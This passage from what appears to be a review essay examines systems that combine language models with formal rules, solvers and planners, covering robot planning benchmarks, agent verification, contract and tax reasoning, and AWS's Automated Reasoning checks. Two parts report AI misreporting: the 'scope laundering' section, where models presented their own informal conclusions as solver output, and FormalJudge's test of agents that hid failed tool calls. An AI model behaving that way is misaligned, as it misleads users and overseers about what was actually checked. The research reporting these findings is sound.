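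Using a single query lowered performance by 5 points on recipes and 11 points on the formal problems. The number of queries does not affect whether a recipe contains nuts, so the drop probably occurs because a stray low score pushes a good plan below α. The planner then returns nothing, and the task counts as a failure. Using more than five queries brought little further gain.

Merging mattered most, probably because many long plans can't reach α without it. Even the full planner succeeded far less often when plans had more than seven steps. Roughly a third of the recipes seem to have been accepted only because a merged group got a higher score than the rule would have given its separate steps. Qu had no independent ratings of the finished recipes, so the higher success rate doesn't show whether merging made a sensible correction or lowered the standard.

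The 11-point drop on recipes under the minimum rule is harder to explain, because a stricter threshold can't be the cause. The minimum rule never gives a plan a lower score than the Łukasiewicz rule does, so at the same α it accepts every plan that the Łukasiewicz rule accepts. It also makes the test for joining two half-plans easier to pass, because it raises the first half's score without raising the score required of it.

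Qu suggests that the minimum rule fits accumulated quality loss less well. That may be true, but the success rate doesn't measure quality loss. The minimum rule is also more lenient, so it may let the planner stop earlier, at plans whose written recipes break a constraint that the planner's checks missed. It also gives many partial plans the same score, which might have made choosing between them harder during the search. The paper doesn't settle the question. It would help to know how many failures were recipes that broke a constraint and how many were cases where the planner returned no plan.

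### The same models as grounders and as planners

Merler and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with their ViPlan benchmark by testing the same models in two roles. They screened 21 open vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and used the five best, all from 2025. As planners, the models chose the actions themselves, and as grounders they only answered yes-or-no questions for a classical planner. Both setups received a new image after every action and could change course.

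The tasks came from two simulated settings. In Blocksworld, the system rearranges coloured blocks into given stacks, and every block is visible. In the household tasks, a robot does chores such as sorting books or putting a bowl in the sink, and it sees only part of the room. Each setting had 25 tasks at each of three difficulty levels.

In the household tasks, the simulator supplied the true facts about anything outside the robot's view, as text for the planner and as predicate values for the grounder. This kept the comparison fair, but neither version had to search for hidden objects, so both success rates are probably higher than they would be in a real home.

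| Setting and role of the model | Simple | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grounder | 67% | 47% | 24% | 46% |
| Blocksworld, planner | 22% | 6% | 1% | 9% |
| Household, grounder | 11% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Household, planner | 58% | 27% | 18% | 34% |

The grounder did far better in Blocksworld and far worse in the household tasks. Merler and colleagues ran each task only once, so small differences in the table mean little, but these gaps are large. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, tested for reference, showed the same pattern.

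The accuracy of the individual answers explains much of it. In Blocksworld, the stronger models were almost always right about whether one block was on another, but they were less accurate about whether a block had nothing on top of it. In the household tasks, even the strongest models were right less than 90% of the time about whether an object was open, within reach or next to another object. "Next to" has borderline cases, so some of these errors may be disagreements with the simulator's cutoff. A graded score could show that a case was close, which a yes-or-no answer cannot.

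For at least one model, success in planning the household tasks depended little on the image. When Merler and colleagues gave this model a blank image, its success rate fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household tasks. Much of a household plan follows from the text alone. Someone who knows that a bowl belongs in the sink can guess that the robot must go to the bowl, pick it up, go to the sink and put it down. The household result is therefore evidence that models have learned the usual steps of chores, but it doesn't show that they perceive a scene better when they also do the planning.

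### A hundred and twenty judgements

A grounder in ViPlan may make up to 120 true-or-false judgements in a single task. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 120 are right is 0.99^120, or about 30%.

| Accuracy of each judgement | Chance that all 20 are right | Chance that all 120 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | about 3 in a million |
| 99% | 82% | 30% |
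| 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

To get all 120 right nine times out of ten, a model would need an accuracy of about 99.91% per judgement. Asking fewer questions can help as much as using a better model. A system that asks only the 20 questions relevant to the goal at 99% accuracy is more likely to make no mistakes than one that asks all 120 at 99.8%, which has a 79% chance.

The calculation only roughly predicts success. Many tasks need fewer judgements, and a mistake about a shelf the robot never uses may do no harm. Errors also aren't independent. A model that misreads a window once will probably misread it again from the same angle, which makes a completely correct set of answers more likely than the table suggests.

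False rejects and false accepts have different effects. In one of Merler and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly classified an orange block as having something on top of it, so the classical planner found no valid plan and the task ended. In another, the model classified an open window as closed, so the planner instructed the robot to open it, and the simulator blocked the action. If the model keeps making this error, the planner can loop endlessly. Giving the model a record of its earlier failed attempts barely changed the success rate.

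In this simulator, a false accept does no more harm than a false reject, because an impossible action changes nothing. In a real kitchen, though, if a model wrongly accepts that almond butter contains no nuts, the cook can still bake the cake and serve it. A success rate that counts both errors equally is therefore a poor guide to choosing a grounder when someone has an allergy.

### Later runs on the same tasks

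Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026), in *SYMBOLIZER*, repeated the ViPlan comparison with a newer low-cost model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the pattern reversed.

| Setting and role of the model | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, grounder | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Blocksworld, planner | 96% | 92% | 44% |
| Household, grounder | 44% | 48% | 0% |
| Household, planner | 8% | 0% | 0% |

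The planner's gains in Blocksworld are plausible, since models have become much better at planning. Its results in the household tasks are surprisingly low, since the best earlier model solved 92% of the simple ones. Azirar and colleagues attribute the generally lower scores in their rerun to the cheaper model, but that doesn't explain why the same model planned so well in Blocksworld. A problem with the set-up or the output format may have lowered the household scores. Either way, the original finding that grounding suits Blocksworld and direct planning suits household tasks doesn't hold for every model.

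The way a system collects its facts also matters. Azirar and colleagues' own system has the model list the objects and then fill in a structured description of how they relate, rather than answer separate yes-or-no questions. The format allows only listed objects and relations that make sense for them. A search program then tries out actions in a simulator. With the same Gemini model, this system solved all the simple and medium Blocksworld tasks and 76% of the hard ones. The ViPlan grounder's poor results with that model are therefore probably due more to the question-by-question procedure and the planning that follows than to how well the model reads images. Azirar and colleagues' system also solved 92%, 88% and 40% of the simple, medium and hard household tasks, but it received the household states as text, so those figures don't measure how well it reads images.

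On six further sets of tasks, the system solved 60 to 100% of the tasks, while the same model writing a plan in one go solved 12 to 44%. The model working alone got no feedback and no second attempt, so the comparison favours the search. Azirar and colleagues also let the model advise the search on which states looked promising, but the result stayed the same on five of the six sets, so the model's useful contribution was describing the scene.

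*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (September 2026) removed the help with hidden objects and tested GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in three roles on 38 household tasks. The model solved 7 tasks as a planner and 9 as a true-or-false grounder. The system solved 27 when it kept the model's probabilities instead of converting them to true or false.

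The improvement comes from plans that work whether or not an uncertain fact is true. In one task, the robot had to bring a bowl hidden in a closed cabinet. The direct planner treated the bowl as within reach, so its plan failed. The probabilistic system allowed for both possibilities and opened the cabinet first, which does no harm if the bowl is elsewhere. The model could also answer that it lacked the evidence to decide, in which case the system used a probability of 0.5, which left its existing estimate unchanged.

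This approach reduces the compounding problem but doesn't remove it. The study proves that the plan covers the true state if the errors in all the probabilities add up to less than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and 120 predicates, the average error must be below 0.0075 for this guarantee to hold, though a plan may still work when the errors are larger. The 38 tasks come from 8 of ViPlan's 16 household task groups, because the planning software sometimes ran without stopping on the others. The researchers didn't choose the groups by success rate, but the results may not carry over to the groups they left out.

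### Turning the rules on and off

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (August 2026) comes closest to isolating the value of the rules. In its system, a vision-language model first looks around a simulated home and records the facts that the goal requires. A language model then plans from that record without seeing more images, while the rules block impossible actions and a search looks further ahead.

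The researchers turned the rules and the search on and off but kept the recorded facts the same, so differences in perception can't explain the results. They used open Qwen3.5 models on 200 tasks in the VirtualHome simulator and 134 in ALFWorld. The table gives success rates for the smallest and largest models, which have 4 billion and 27 billion parameters.

| Planning method | VirtualHome, 4B | VirtualHome, 27B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 27B |
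|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor search | 66.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Rules only | 84.0% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 78.0% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 29.2% |
| Both | 94.5% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, the larger model needed only one of the two, rules or search. In ALFWorld, where some plans run to 30 actions, it needed both. With rules alone, every action the model takes is possible, but the sequence may never reach the goal. With search alone, the model can waste attempts on actions the robot can't carry out. Letting the model reason at length before answering was no substitute, as the 27B model then solved 59.0% of the VirtualHome tasks and 16.9% of the ALFWorld tasks.

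"Search only" still uses formal planning methods to estimate the distance to the goal and to recognise a valid plan. The comparison therefore measures the value of blocking impossible actions as the model writes them, not the value of having a formal description at all. Each search was also limited to 250 seconds, so part of the benefit of blocking may come from the time saved on impossible plans, and a longer search without blocking might close some of the gap.

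Most of the remaining failures came from errors in the recorded facts. With the 27B model, the full system failed on 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Some errors came from small objects that blend into their background, such as a fork on a tabletop of similar colour. The system keeps such errors rare by recording only facts that matter for the goal, and by accepting an object's location only after seeing the object from several viewpoints or successfully handling it. These two restrictions account for much of the difference from ViPlan, where the grounder answered many more questions, usually from one image.

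The experiments also avoided two other sources of error, because no model had to translate the goals, which came from the benchmarks' own formal descriptions, and the rules had to match only a simulator with a fixed list of actions. Gemini 3 Flash, a strong model, was also competitive on the easier tasks when working directly from images. It solved 91.0% of tasks in VirtualHome but only 50.8% in ALFWorld, and newer models would probably do better.

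In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested rules without a grounder. A language model writes a plan for a simulated household robot, and about 250 lines of hand-written code check each action before the robot takes it. The code keeps its own record of where the robot is, what it has found and what it is holding. For example, it rejects "pick up the potato" if the robot hasn't found the potato or is already holding something. The model then rewrites the faulty part of the plan.

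Across four models and 38 tasks, the rules blocked 206 actions. For plans that a model wrote in one go, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by 10.7 percentage points. Three planning methods with more structure gained between 1.6 and 8.1 points. These gains were not statistically significant, probably because those methods made fewer mistakes without the rules. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and dated from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes for the rules to catch. But the check takes about 0.008 milliseconds per plan, so it is worth having even if it rarely finds a mistake.

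The share of accepted steps is a limited measure, because removing an impossible step raises it even if the robot gets no closer to finishing the task. Bui and colleagues also tested their system with and without the rules on 305 tasks from an independent benchmark with its own scoring method. With the rules, the share of plans that could run rose by 3.6 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3.7 for a 3-billion-parameter model, but fell by 1.5 for a 14-billion-parameter model. The rules didn't change how often the plans achieved the right result, because a robot can carry out every step correctly and still put the wrong object in the fridge.

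## Controlled experiments in judging contracts, cases and agents' work

Systems that separate a model's answers from written rules can also produce verdicts, such as whether an AI agent followed its instructions or whether a contract supports a claim. Verdicts are easier to mark than plans because researchers can compare each one with a reference answer. Most of these systems use true-or-false facts instead of graded scores, so the experiments are a better test of separating answers from rules than of scoring vague conditions.

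### A hotel booked one day early

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a booking site. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' work. In its example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and says that if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March.

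FormalJudge first collects small facts from the record of what the agent did. Ordinary code reads structured fields, such as prices, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about the rest. The system writes the user's requirements as formulas and passes them, with the facts, to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. In one example, a trip costs $750 in total against a budget of $800, but the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel stay begins on 15 March. The trip meets the budget but breaks the date rule, so the verdict is "unsafe". A model reading the whole record at once might miss the one-day mismatch.

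The published example also contains a translation error. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the formula only requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival. A booking from 20 March would satisfy the formula but leave the traveller without a hotel for the first four nights.

Such errors are a bigger risk here than in Qu's planner, where people define the rules in advance. In FormalJudge's test of safe tool use, Claude 4.5 Opus broke the requirements into conditions and wrote the rules. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the system's remaining mistakes to this step and to extracting facts.

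### How much better than a model judge?

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on the work of agents built on seven models, with Claude 4.5 Opus as the main judge. They report an average gain of 16.6% over model judges. Their detailed results, averaged over the seven agent models, show a gain of 17.7 percentage points over a judge that only read the record and 11.3 points over one that wrote and ran its own Python script to check it.

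| Test | Plain model judge | Judge with a Python script | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe use of tools | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Errands such as food delivery and travel | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Honest reporting of failed work | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

In the third test, a judge with 7 billion parameters using FormalJudge was over 90% accurate in judging agents with 72 billion. This is plausible, since even a small model can usually tell whether a tool returned an error message. The accuracy of ordinary model judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

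But the third test also favours FormalJudge. Zhou and colleagues broke the agents' tools in some runs, and counted a run as dishonest if the agent gave a full answer without mentioning the problem. One of FormalJudge's formulas checks for almost the same thing: a failed tool, a substantive answer and no disclosure of the problem. The plain judge was only asked whether the agent was honest or deceptive. Giving both judges the definition would have been fairer, and would probably have narrowed the gap.

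The reference labels are another weakness. According to the main text, three frontier models, including the main judge, Claude 4.5 Opus, judged each record three times, and the majority verdict became the label. The appendices give different sources for each test, and for the errands they list only Claude, using extended reasoning and a ten-part checklist. As a plain judge, Claude matched the errand labels only 66% of the time, so helping to set them gave it no great advantage by itself. The checklist is a bigger concern because it covers budgets, timing and arithmetic, much like FormalJudge's own questions. Some of FormalJudge's gain may therefore come from imitating the labelling procedure more closely. Comparing a few hundred verdicts with human ones would show how much this matters, and whether Claude's severity affected both the labels and the verdicts.

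### Small questions or the solver?

FormalJudge changes two things at once by asking small questions and having a solver combine the answers. Zhou and colleagues give much of the credit to the solver. They argue that a Python script checks only the case at hand, while a program in Dafny, a language with machine-checked proofs, can be proved correct for all possible inputs.

That is an advantage for a rule that someone will use many times, but it adds little to the verdict on a single trip with known dates and prices. Most of the published formulas join a handful of true-or-false values with "and", "or" and "not", which any programming language can do. In the honest-reporting test, the settings list Python as the language that the Dafny code compiles to, for speed. The judges with Python scripts probably did worse because they wrote a script from the record in one go, while FormalJudge first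 asked 15 separate questions, each with only the relevant part of the record.

A decisive experiment would keep the answers to the small questions fixed and have the model, a short program and the solver each combine them. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar setup, in which a judge extracts four facts and then decides without a solver, but they leave it out of their main results. In the errand test, one model made the final decision by combining the solver's result with another model's opinion.

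Experiments without a solver suggest that the choice of questions put to the model matters a lot. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had models judge whether a reference text fully supported an answer. On questions with several correct answers, splitting the answer into claims and checking each one made the judges 7 to 16 points less accurate than judging the answer as a whole did. Every claim in an incomplete answer can be true, and this procedure doesn't prompt the judge to look for what is missing. Splitting the reference into claims and checking whether the answer covered each one made the judges 12.5 to 21 points more accurate than judging the answer as a whole did.

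That gain is about as large as FormalJudge's and has the same weakness, which is that the questions closely matched the labels. Zhang had created the incomplete answers by keeping only half of the correct ones, so checking for missing items was almost the same as the task itself.

*SESSE* (2026) found no significant difference in accuracy between using sub-questions and judging the whole answer step by step when the judge was a capable model. The sub-questions made it easier to see where a judgement had gone wrong, but the largest version used about 282 model calls per example, although capable judges needed far fewer.

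Most of FormalJudge's gain therefore probably comes from asking the right small questions. Combining the answers in code is still worthwhile, because the same answers then always produce the same verdict and a reader can check that step by hand.

### Five models on contract clauses

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) compared a solver and a model on the same formulas, using material from real confidentiality agreements. For each clause and statement, the system had to decide whether the statement follows from the clause, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). In logic, a statement follows from a clause if the clause can't be true while the statement is false.

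This standard is stricter than ordinary legal reading. For example, most readers would conclude that a clause covering all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed" covers spoken information. Wang and colleagues labelled that conclusion neutral, because it needs the extra assumption that speech is one of these forms. When they relabelled 400 existing examples by this standard, 71 changed from "follows" to neutral. Two trained annotators agreed on 81% of labels and disagreed mostly about whether a statement was "follows" or neutral.

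In the direct method, the model answered from the text. In the other two, the model first translated the clause and statement into formulas, then either reasoned over them itself or passed them to Z3. The last two columns give the share of all cases in which the system answered "follows" when the correct answer was neutral.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, model over formulas | Accuracy, solver | Unsupported "follows", direct | Unsupported "follows", solver |
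|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

The solver was less accurate than the model reasoning over the same formulas in every comparison. For DeepSeek and Llama, it did worse than a system that always answered "neutral" (48%). But it produced far fewer unsupported conclusions than direct prompting, though it missed more valid ones. With DeepSeek, for example, the share of cases in which the system answered "neutral" when the statement did follow rose from 9.8% to 21.5%. A lawyer might accept that trade, because a missed conclusion means some extra reading, while an unsupported one could lead a client to rely on a right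 that the contract doesn't give.

Part of the improvement comes from cases where the solver gave no answer. After three attempts at repair, 24% of DeepSeek's programs and 29% of Llama's were still unusable, and an unusable program can't support a false conclusion. Claude had no unusable programs, but the published error types for its solver route total 12% of cases, while its overall error rate was 25.5%. Even if every error missing from that breakdown were an unsupported "follows", the rate of unsupported "follows" answers would be 17.4%, still below the 20.3% for direct prompting.

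Most of Claude's improvement came before the solver ran. Its rate of unsupported "follows" answers fell from 20.3% to 8.9% when it wrote the formulas and reasoned over them itself, and to 3.9% with the solver. For GPT-OSS, the rate was slightly higher with the solver (8.2%) than with the model's own reasoning (7.4%).

### Scope laundering

When the models reasoned over the formulas, the prompt asked them for the result of running the solver. They often reported that a statement followed from the clause or contradicted it, although Z3 returned "neutral" on the same formulas. Wang and colleagues use the term "scope laundering" for this practice of reasoning informally and presenting the conclusion as the output of a formal procedure that was never carried out. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding the unusable programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

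A laundered answer can still be correct. Claude's own verdicts were more accurate than the solver's, perhaps because Claude could make up for something its formulas left out. Laundering is harmful because a reader believes a proof exists and so has no reason to check the conclusion.

A separate program must therefore execute the rules outside the model, and both the verdict and the record must come from that program's output. In the cake example, a model's statement that almond butter "passed the nut rule" is just another model answer, and doesn't show that a lookup in the food database took place.

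Running the checker separately doesn't help if the model has added premises of its own. One clause required each party to return materials on request, and the statement to test was that the recipient may keep some information afterwards. The model's translation included permissions and continuing duties that the clause did not contain. A solver would treat these as part of the contract.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" verdict, then letting a lawyer accept or reject them. For the clause on disclosed information, the lawyer would only have to confirm that speech counts as a form of disclosure. This would keep the solver strict while recovering some conclusions that depend on common sense, but nobody has yet tested it on these contracts.

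### Tax rules written by people

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these experiments to the pure design, because people had already written all the rules. It used a public set of US tax cases with statutes that experts had encoded in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The models translated only the facts of each case and the question, and Prolog worked out the answer. For comparison, the same models answered directly with the full text of the statutes in the prompt.

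The researchers also changed numbers in the statutes, in the cases, or in both. GPT-5's results are fairly typical of the stronger models.

| Type of question | GPT-5 answering directly | GPT-5 with Prolog |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with arithmetic | 98% | 95% |
| The same, with numbers changed in rules and cases | 73% | 95% |
| Exact amount of tax | 80% | 83% |
| The same, with numbers changed in rules and cases | 74% | 89% |
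| Yes or no, without arithmetic | 90% | 81% |

On the original cases, Prolog helps less as models improve. It raised GPT-4o's score on exact amounts from 10% to 82%, but GPT-5.1's only from 82% to 83%. The larger gap on the changed cases suggests that models had partly memorised the originals. Scores may also have fallen because the wrong amounts in the new yes-or-no questions were within 5% of the right ones, which made them hard to reject by rough calculation.

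This is good evidence for the benefit that Qu calls control. When someone changes a figure in a written rule, the solver applies the new figure, while a model given the new text may still answer wrongly. The study changed only numbers and dates, so it doesn't show what happens when someone adds an exception or rewrites a rule.

Direct answers were better on questions without arithmetic, such as whether a person counts as a dependant. Experts wrote the rules and Prolog follows them exactly, so the mistakes must come mainly from translating the facts. If a child lives with a parent but the model records this in a form that doesn't match the rules, the solver finds no dependant. A model answering directly from the story would avoid this error.

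### The word "reasonable"

Tax law suits this approach because most of its conditions are precise. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, discuss what lawyers call open-textured terms, such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable", which legislators leave vague on purpose so that courts can decide case by case. They argue that nobody can break these terms down into well-defined factors, and that applying them takes knowledge of social norms that no database contains. If they are right, small yes-or-no questions can't replace judgement about whether such a term applies.

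Heydari and Leowald (2026) accept in *Closing the Loop* that no formal system can supply the judgement, but argue that a program can still check the structure around it. Their example is a five-factor US constitutional test of whether an activity affects trade between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The factors include whether the activity is economic and whether its effect on trade is too remote. In their proposed system, a model marks each factor as supporting the regulation, opposing it or neutral, and gives a written reason. The program checks that every factor has an answer and that the answers are in the right order and consistent with each other, but it can't confirm that the activity is economic.

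The reply works well where courts have set a test with listed factors. Where the law uses only a word like "reasonable", the checker can confirm little more than that the model answered the question and gave a reason. It can still enforce precise conditions that apply alongside the vague one, such as a complaint deadline that defeats a late claim however unreasonable the seller was. The order of steps can also be a matter of interpretation. One of Heydari and Leowald's rules is that a regulation fails if the activity isn't economic, whatever the other factors, and the checker would enforce this even if a court disagreed.

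Heydari and Leowald also expect precedent to make vague terms more precise. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a court has ruled that a moped counts as a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court would have to rule the same way on an equally dangerous motor scooter. Whether an ambulance counts would still be an open question, because the earlier court did not consider emergency use.

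A case in Heydari and Leowald's footnotes shows that precedent doesn't always settle a question for good. A US appeals court treated an earlier ruling on a floating construction platform as settling that a dredge was not a "vessel". The Supreme Court reversed the decision and held that the dredge was a vessel. A system that had turned the earlier ruling into a fixed rule would have reached the wrong answer, even though its proof was valid. Heydari and Leowald have not yet tested their design against other systems.

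With a graded score, the model could rate the seller's conduct as a whole instead of splitting "reasonable" into factors. But Linna and Linna also insist that courts must justify each step in a way the parties can challenge. The losing party has no reasoning to challenge in a score of 0.6 against a threshold of 0.7 unless the record also contains the reasons and comparable cases. Linna and Linna consider combining a model with rules feasible for small consumer claims, with unclear cases going to a person.

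### A sentence for a small drug sale

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the legal system L4L, called L4M in its first version, on a Chinese case in which a man sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets for 1,000 yuan. One model produces a prosecutor's reading of the case, which emphasises that he had reoffended within five years. Another produces a defence reading, which emphasises the small quantity and his full confession. A third model converts their findings into formal facts, and the solver Z3 tests which statutes apply.

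For drug trafficking, the solver tries four sentencing ranges in order of severity. The first two require larger quantities or severe circumstances. The third, three to seven years, covers a small quantity with "serious" circumstances, and the fourth, up to three years, covers a small quantity without them. The solver selected the fourth. A judge model then chose a sentence of two years with a fine of 10,000 yuan. The real court had imposed one year and two months with a fine of 11,000 yuan.

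Both prison terms are within the range, so checking them against the rules couldn't show that the model's was ten months too long. The model chose the term by itself, with no named condition or score that someone could inspect. "Serious" is also a vague predicate, and here it determines whether three years is the maximum sentence or the minimum. L4L treats it as true or false, using listed circumstances such as leading a gang or armed protection. Chen and colleagues leave open-textured terms to future work.

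Across a large set of criminal cases, L4L identified the relevant statutes better than the other models. Its sentences were off by 17.3 months on average, compared with 24.7 for GPT-4o and 16.0 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the researchers supplied the correct statutes, L4L had the smallest error, at 12.1 months. About 94% of its sentences were legally valid, almost the same as for o4-mini without a solver. If the rules strictly blocked invalid sentences, none should get through, so in the remaining 6% L4L either reached no sentence or let the judge model go outside the legal range.

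Chen and colleagues also report that removing the solver raised the average error to 25.3 months. But all three published figures for this version are identical to those for GPT-4o with a statute search, so the comparison seems to have removed the prosecutor and defence models as well. It therefore can't show how much the solver contributed, and the FormalJudge experiments lack that evidence too.

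L4L also handles conflicts in a risky way. When its solver finds a contradiction, L4L has a model revise or drop the facts or statutes involved, up to three times, whereas Qu's planner looks for another plan when it rejects one. L4L's revisions can correct a misreading, but they can also remove a true fact. A safer version would keep the original facts in the record and allow a change only if the case file supports it.

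In a successor called LexGuard, a model still drafts the rules, but before any case arrives. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, accept a rule only after checking its syntax, looking for contradictions and overly broad conditions, and confirming that known cases trigger the expected statutes. They also test whole systems by changing one detail of a case at a time. Changing the defendant's gender or retelling the case emotionally should not affect the verdict, while changing a quantity or adding a finding of self-defence may properly affect it. Such tests can expose a biased grounder even when nobody knows the correct verdict. For a vague term, someone must first decide which details are relevant, and two judges may disagree about that too.

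## Systems built for use and what an auditor can recover

Qu claimed that separating the model from the rules helps with auditing and control, but tested neither. Four systems outside recipe planning allow a partial test: a commercial product from Amazon, a public research service, and two prototypes. In all four, a model turns text into formal statements and a program works out what follows from them. None gives vague conditions a graded score, so they are better evidence about recording rules and facts than about recording scores.

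### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. AWS made it generally available in August 2025 (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). A customer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models turn it into variables and if-then rules for the customer to review and test.

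In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a full-time employee of 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot replies that the employee is eligible. Models translate the exchange into two facts (full-time, 18 months) and one claim (eligible). A solver then finds that the claim follows from a rule granting leave to full-time staff after 12 months, and returns "valid".

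Three models translate each exchange independently, and the solver compares their translations. The confidence score is the share of models that agree, and by default all three must. If too few agree, the service returns "translation ambiguous", with up to two competing readings and scenarios in which they differ. For example, one model might record "2 years" as 24 months and another as 2. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends improving the variable's description in such cases, asking the user when the question is unclear, and lowering the required agreement only as a last resort.

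This confidence score measures how closely the models agree, whereas a graded score measures how well an ingredient works as a substitute. Three models may all rate an ingredient as a borderline substitute. They may also give the same rating because they make the same error.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) reports that the service exceeds 99% "soundness", which it defines as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. A service that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. The benchmark had 1,131 valid answers and 558 others.

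| Method | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, all three models agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

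At its default setting, the service approved only 15% of the valid answers. Its approvals were wrong about as often as those of the judge with extended thinking (5.6% versus 7.3%, a difference within the range of chance), so most of its high soundness comes from approving fewer answers. That can suit a bank or a hospital, but the word "valid" still needs checking.

The service does make that checking easier. Each "valid" result comes with the translated facts, the rules that support the claim and a list of passages the models could not translate. The list matters because the solver ignores those passages. In one of AWS's examples, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. If no variable covers whether a note is genuine, the result may still be "valid".

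The service also returns its findings without blocking anything, as AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains. A rule therefore becomes a hard constraint only if the customer's own software uses those findings to enforce it.

### When a majority picks the weaker rule

Agreement between translations is a weak test when the original sentence is ambiguous. "Safe for a guest with a nut allergy" could mean only that a product contains no nuts, or also that it comes from a factory that handles none. If two out of three models translate it the first way, a majority vote selects that reading, and the result doesn't show that the factory might matter.

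*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proposes a method that keeps such questions visible. Models write several candidate formulas, and a solver orders them from strict to loose. Starting from a strict formula, a model moves to looser ones and judges at each step whether the newly admitted cases still satisfy the original sentence. The search stops when they don't, which leaves the loosest formula that is still strict enough to enforce. A second search starts from the loose end and finds the strictest formula that the sentence definitely requires. The cases between the two results are still in doubt. For the allergy, these would be nut-free products from factories that handle nuts, so the host needs to ask the guest about them.

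On 20 statements about cloud security that experts judged, majority voting chose an unsafe formula five times and the new method never did. With so few cases, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Among 152 further statements, the researchers found three unsafe choices, but they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged. Although both researchers did the work at AWS, the method is not part of the product described above. That product requires unanimous agreement by default, which is stricter than a majority vote, so its error rate may be lower than the one in four found for majority voting.

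### Showing the user the exact rule

ABDA-NL is a public web service for exploring arguments. Bowers, Caminada and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in *ABDA-NL* on a court case about who owned a baseball. A scenario contains facts, assumptions and rules, some of which allow exceptions. A program builds every argument that follows from the scenario and labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. The language model plays no part in the labelling.

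To add a rule, a user describes it in plain English, and the model proposes a formal version. Ordinary code rejects proposals with missing names or impossible structures, and the model gets three attempts. A second model call may produce a warning that the proposal doesn't match the request. The user then sees the rule as a sentence and in formal notation, and can apply, refine or cancel it.

The program builds the sentence from a template, so the model can't make a rule sound more reasonable than it is by paraphrasing it. But the template uses a glossary in which the model writes the entry for any new term, and a misleading entry would make the sentence misleading too. Bowers and colleagues don't report how often users notice a wrong proposal.

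A model may be added to the service only if it passes every built-in scenario each time the tests are repeated. Its quotations must appear word for word in the source documents, the labels it reports must match the program's, and each proposal must be the expected type of change. A recipe planner could use a similar test, admitting a new model only if its scores for the anchor cases stay within a set distance of the bakers' scores on every repetition.

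Users can also switch an assumption off and see which conclusions would change before they confirm. Similarly, before the host lowers α, a planner could list the rejected plans that would pass at the lower value.

### A source for every rule

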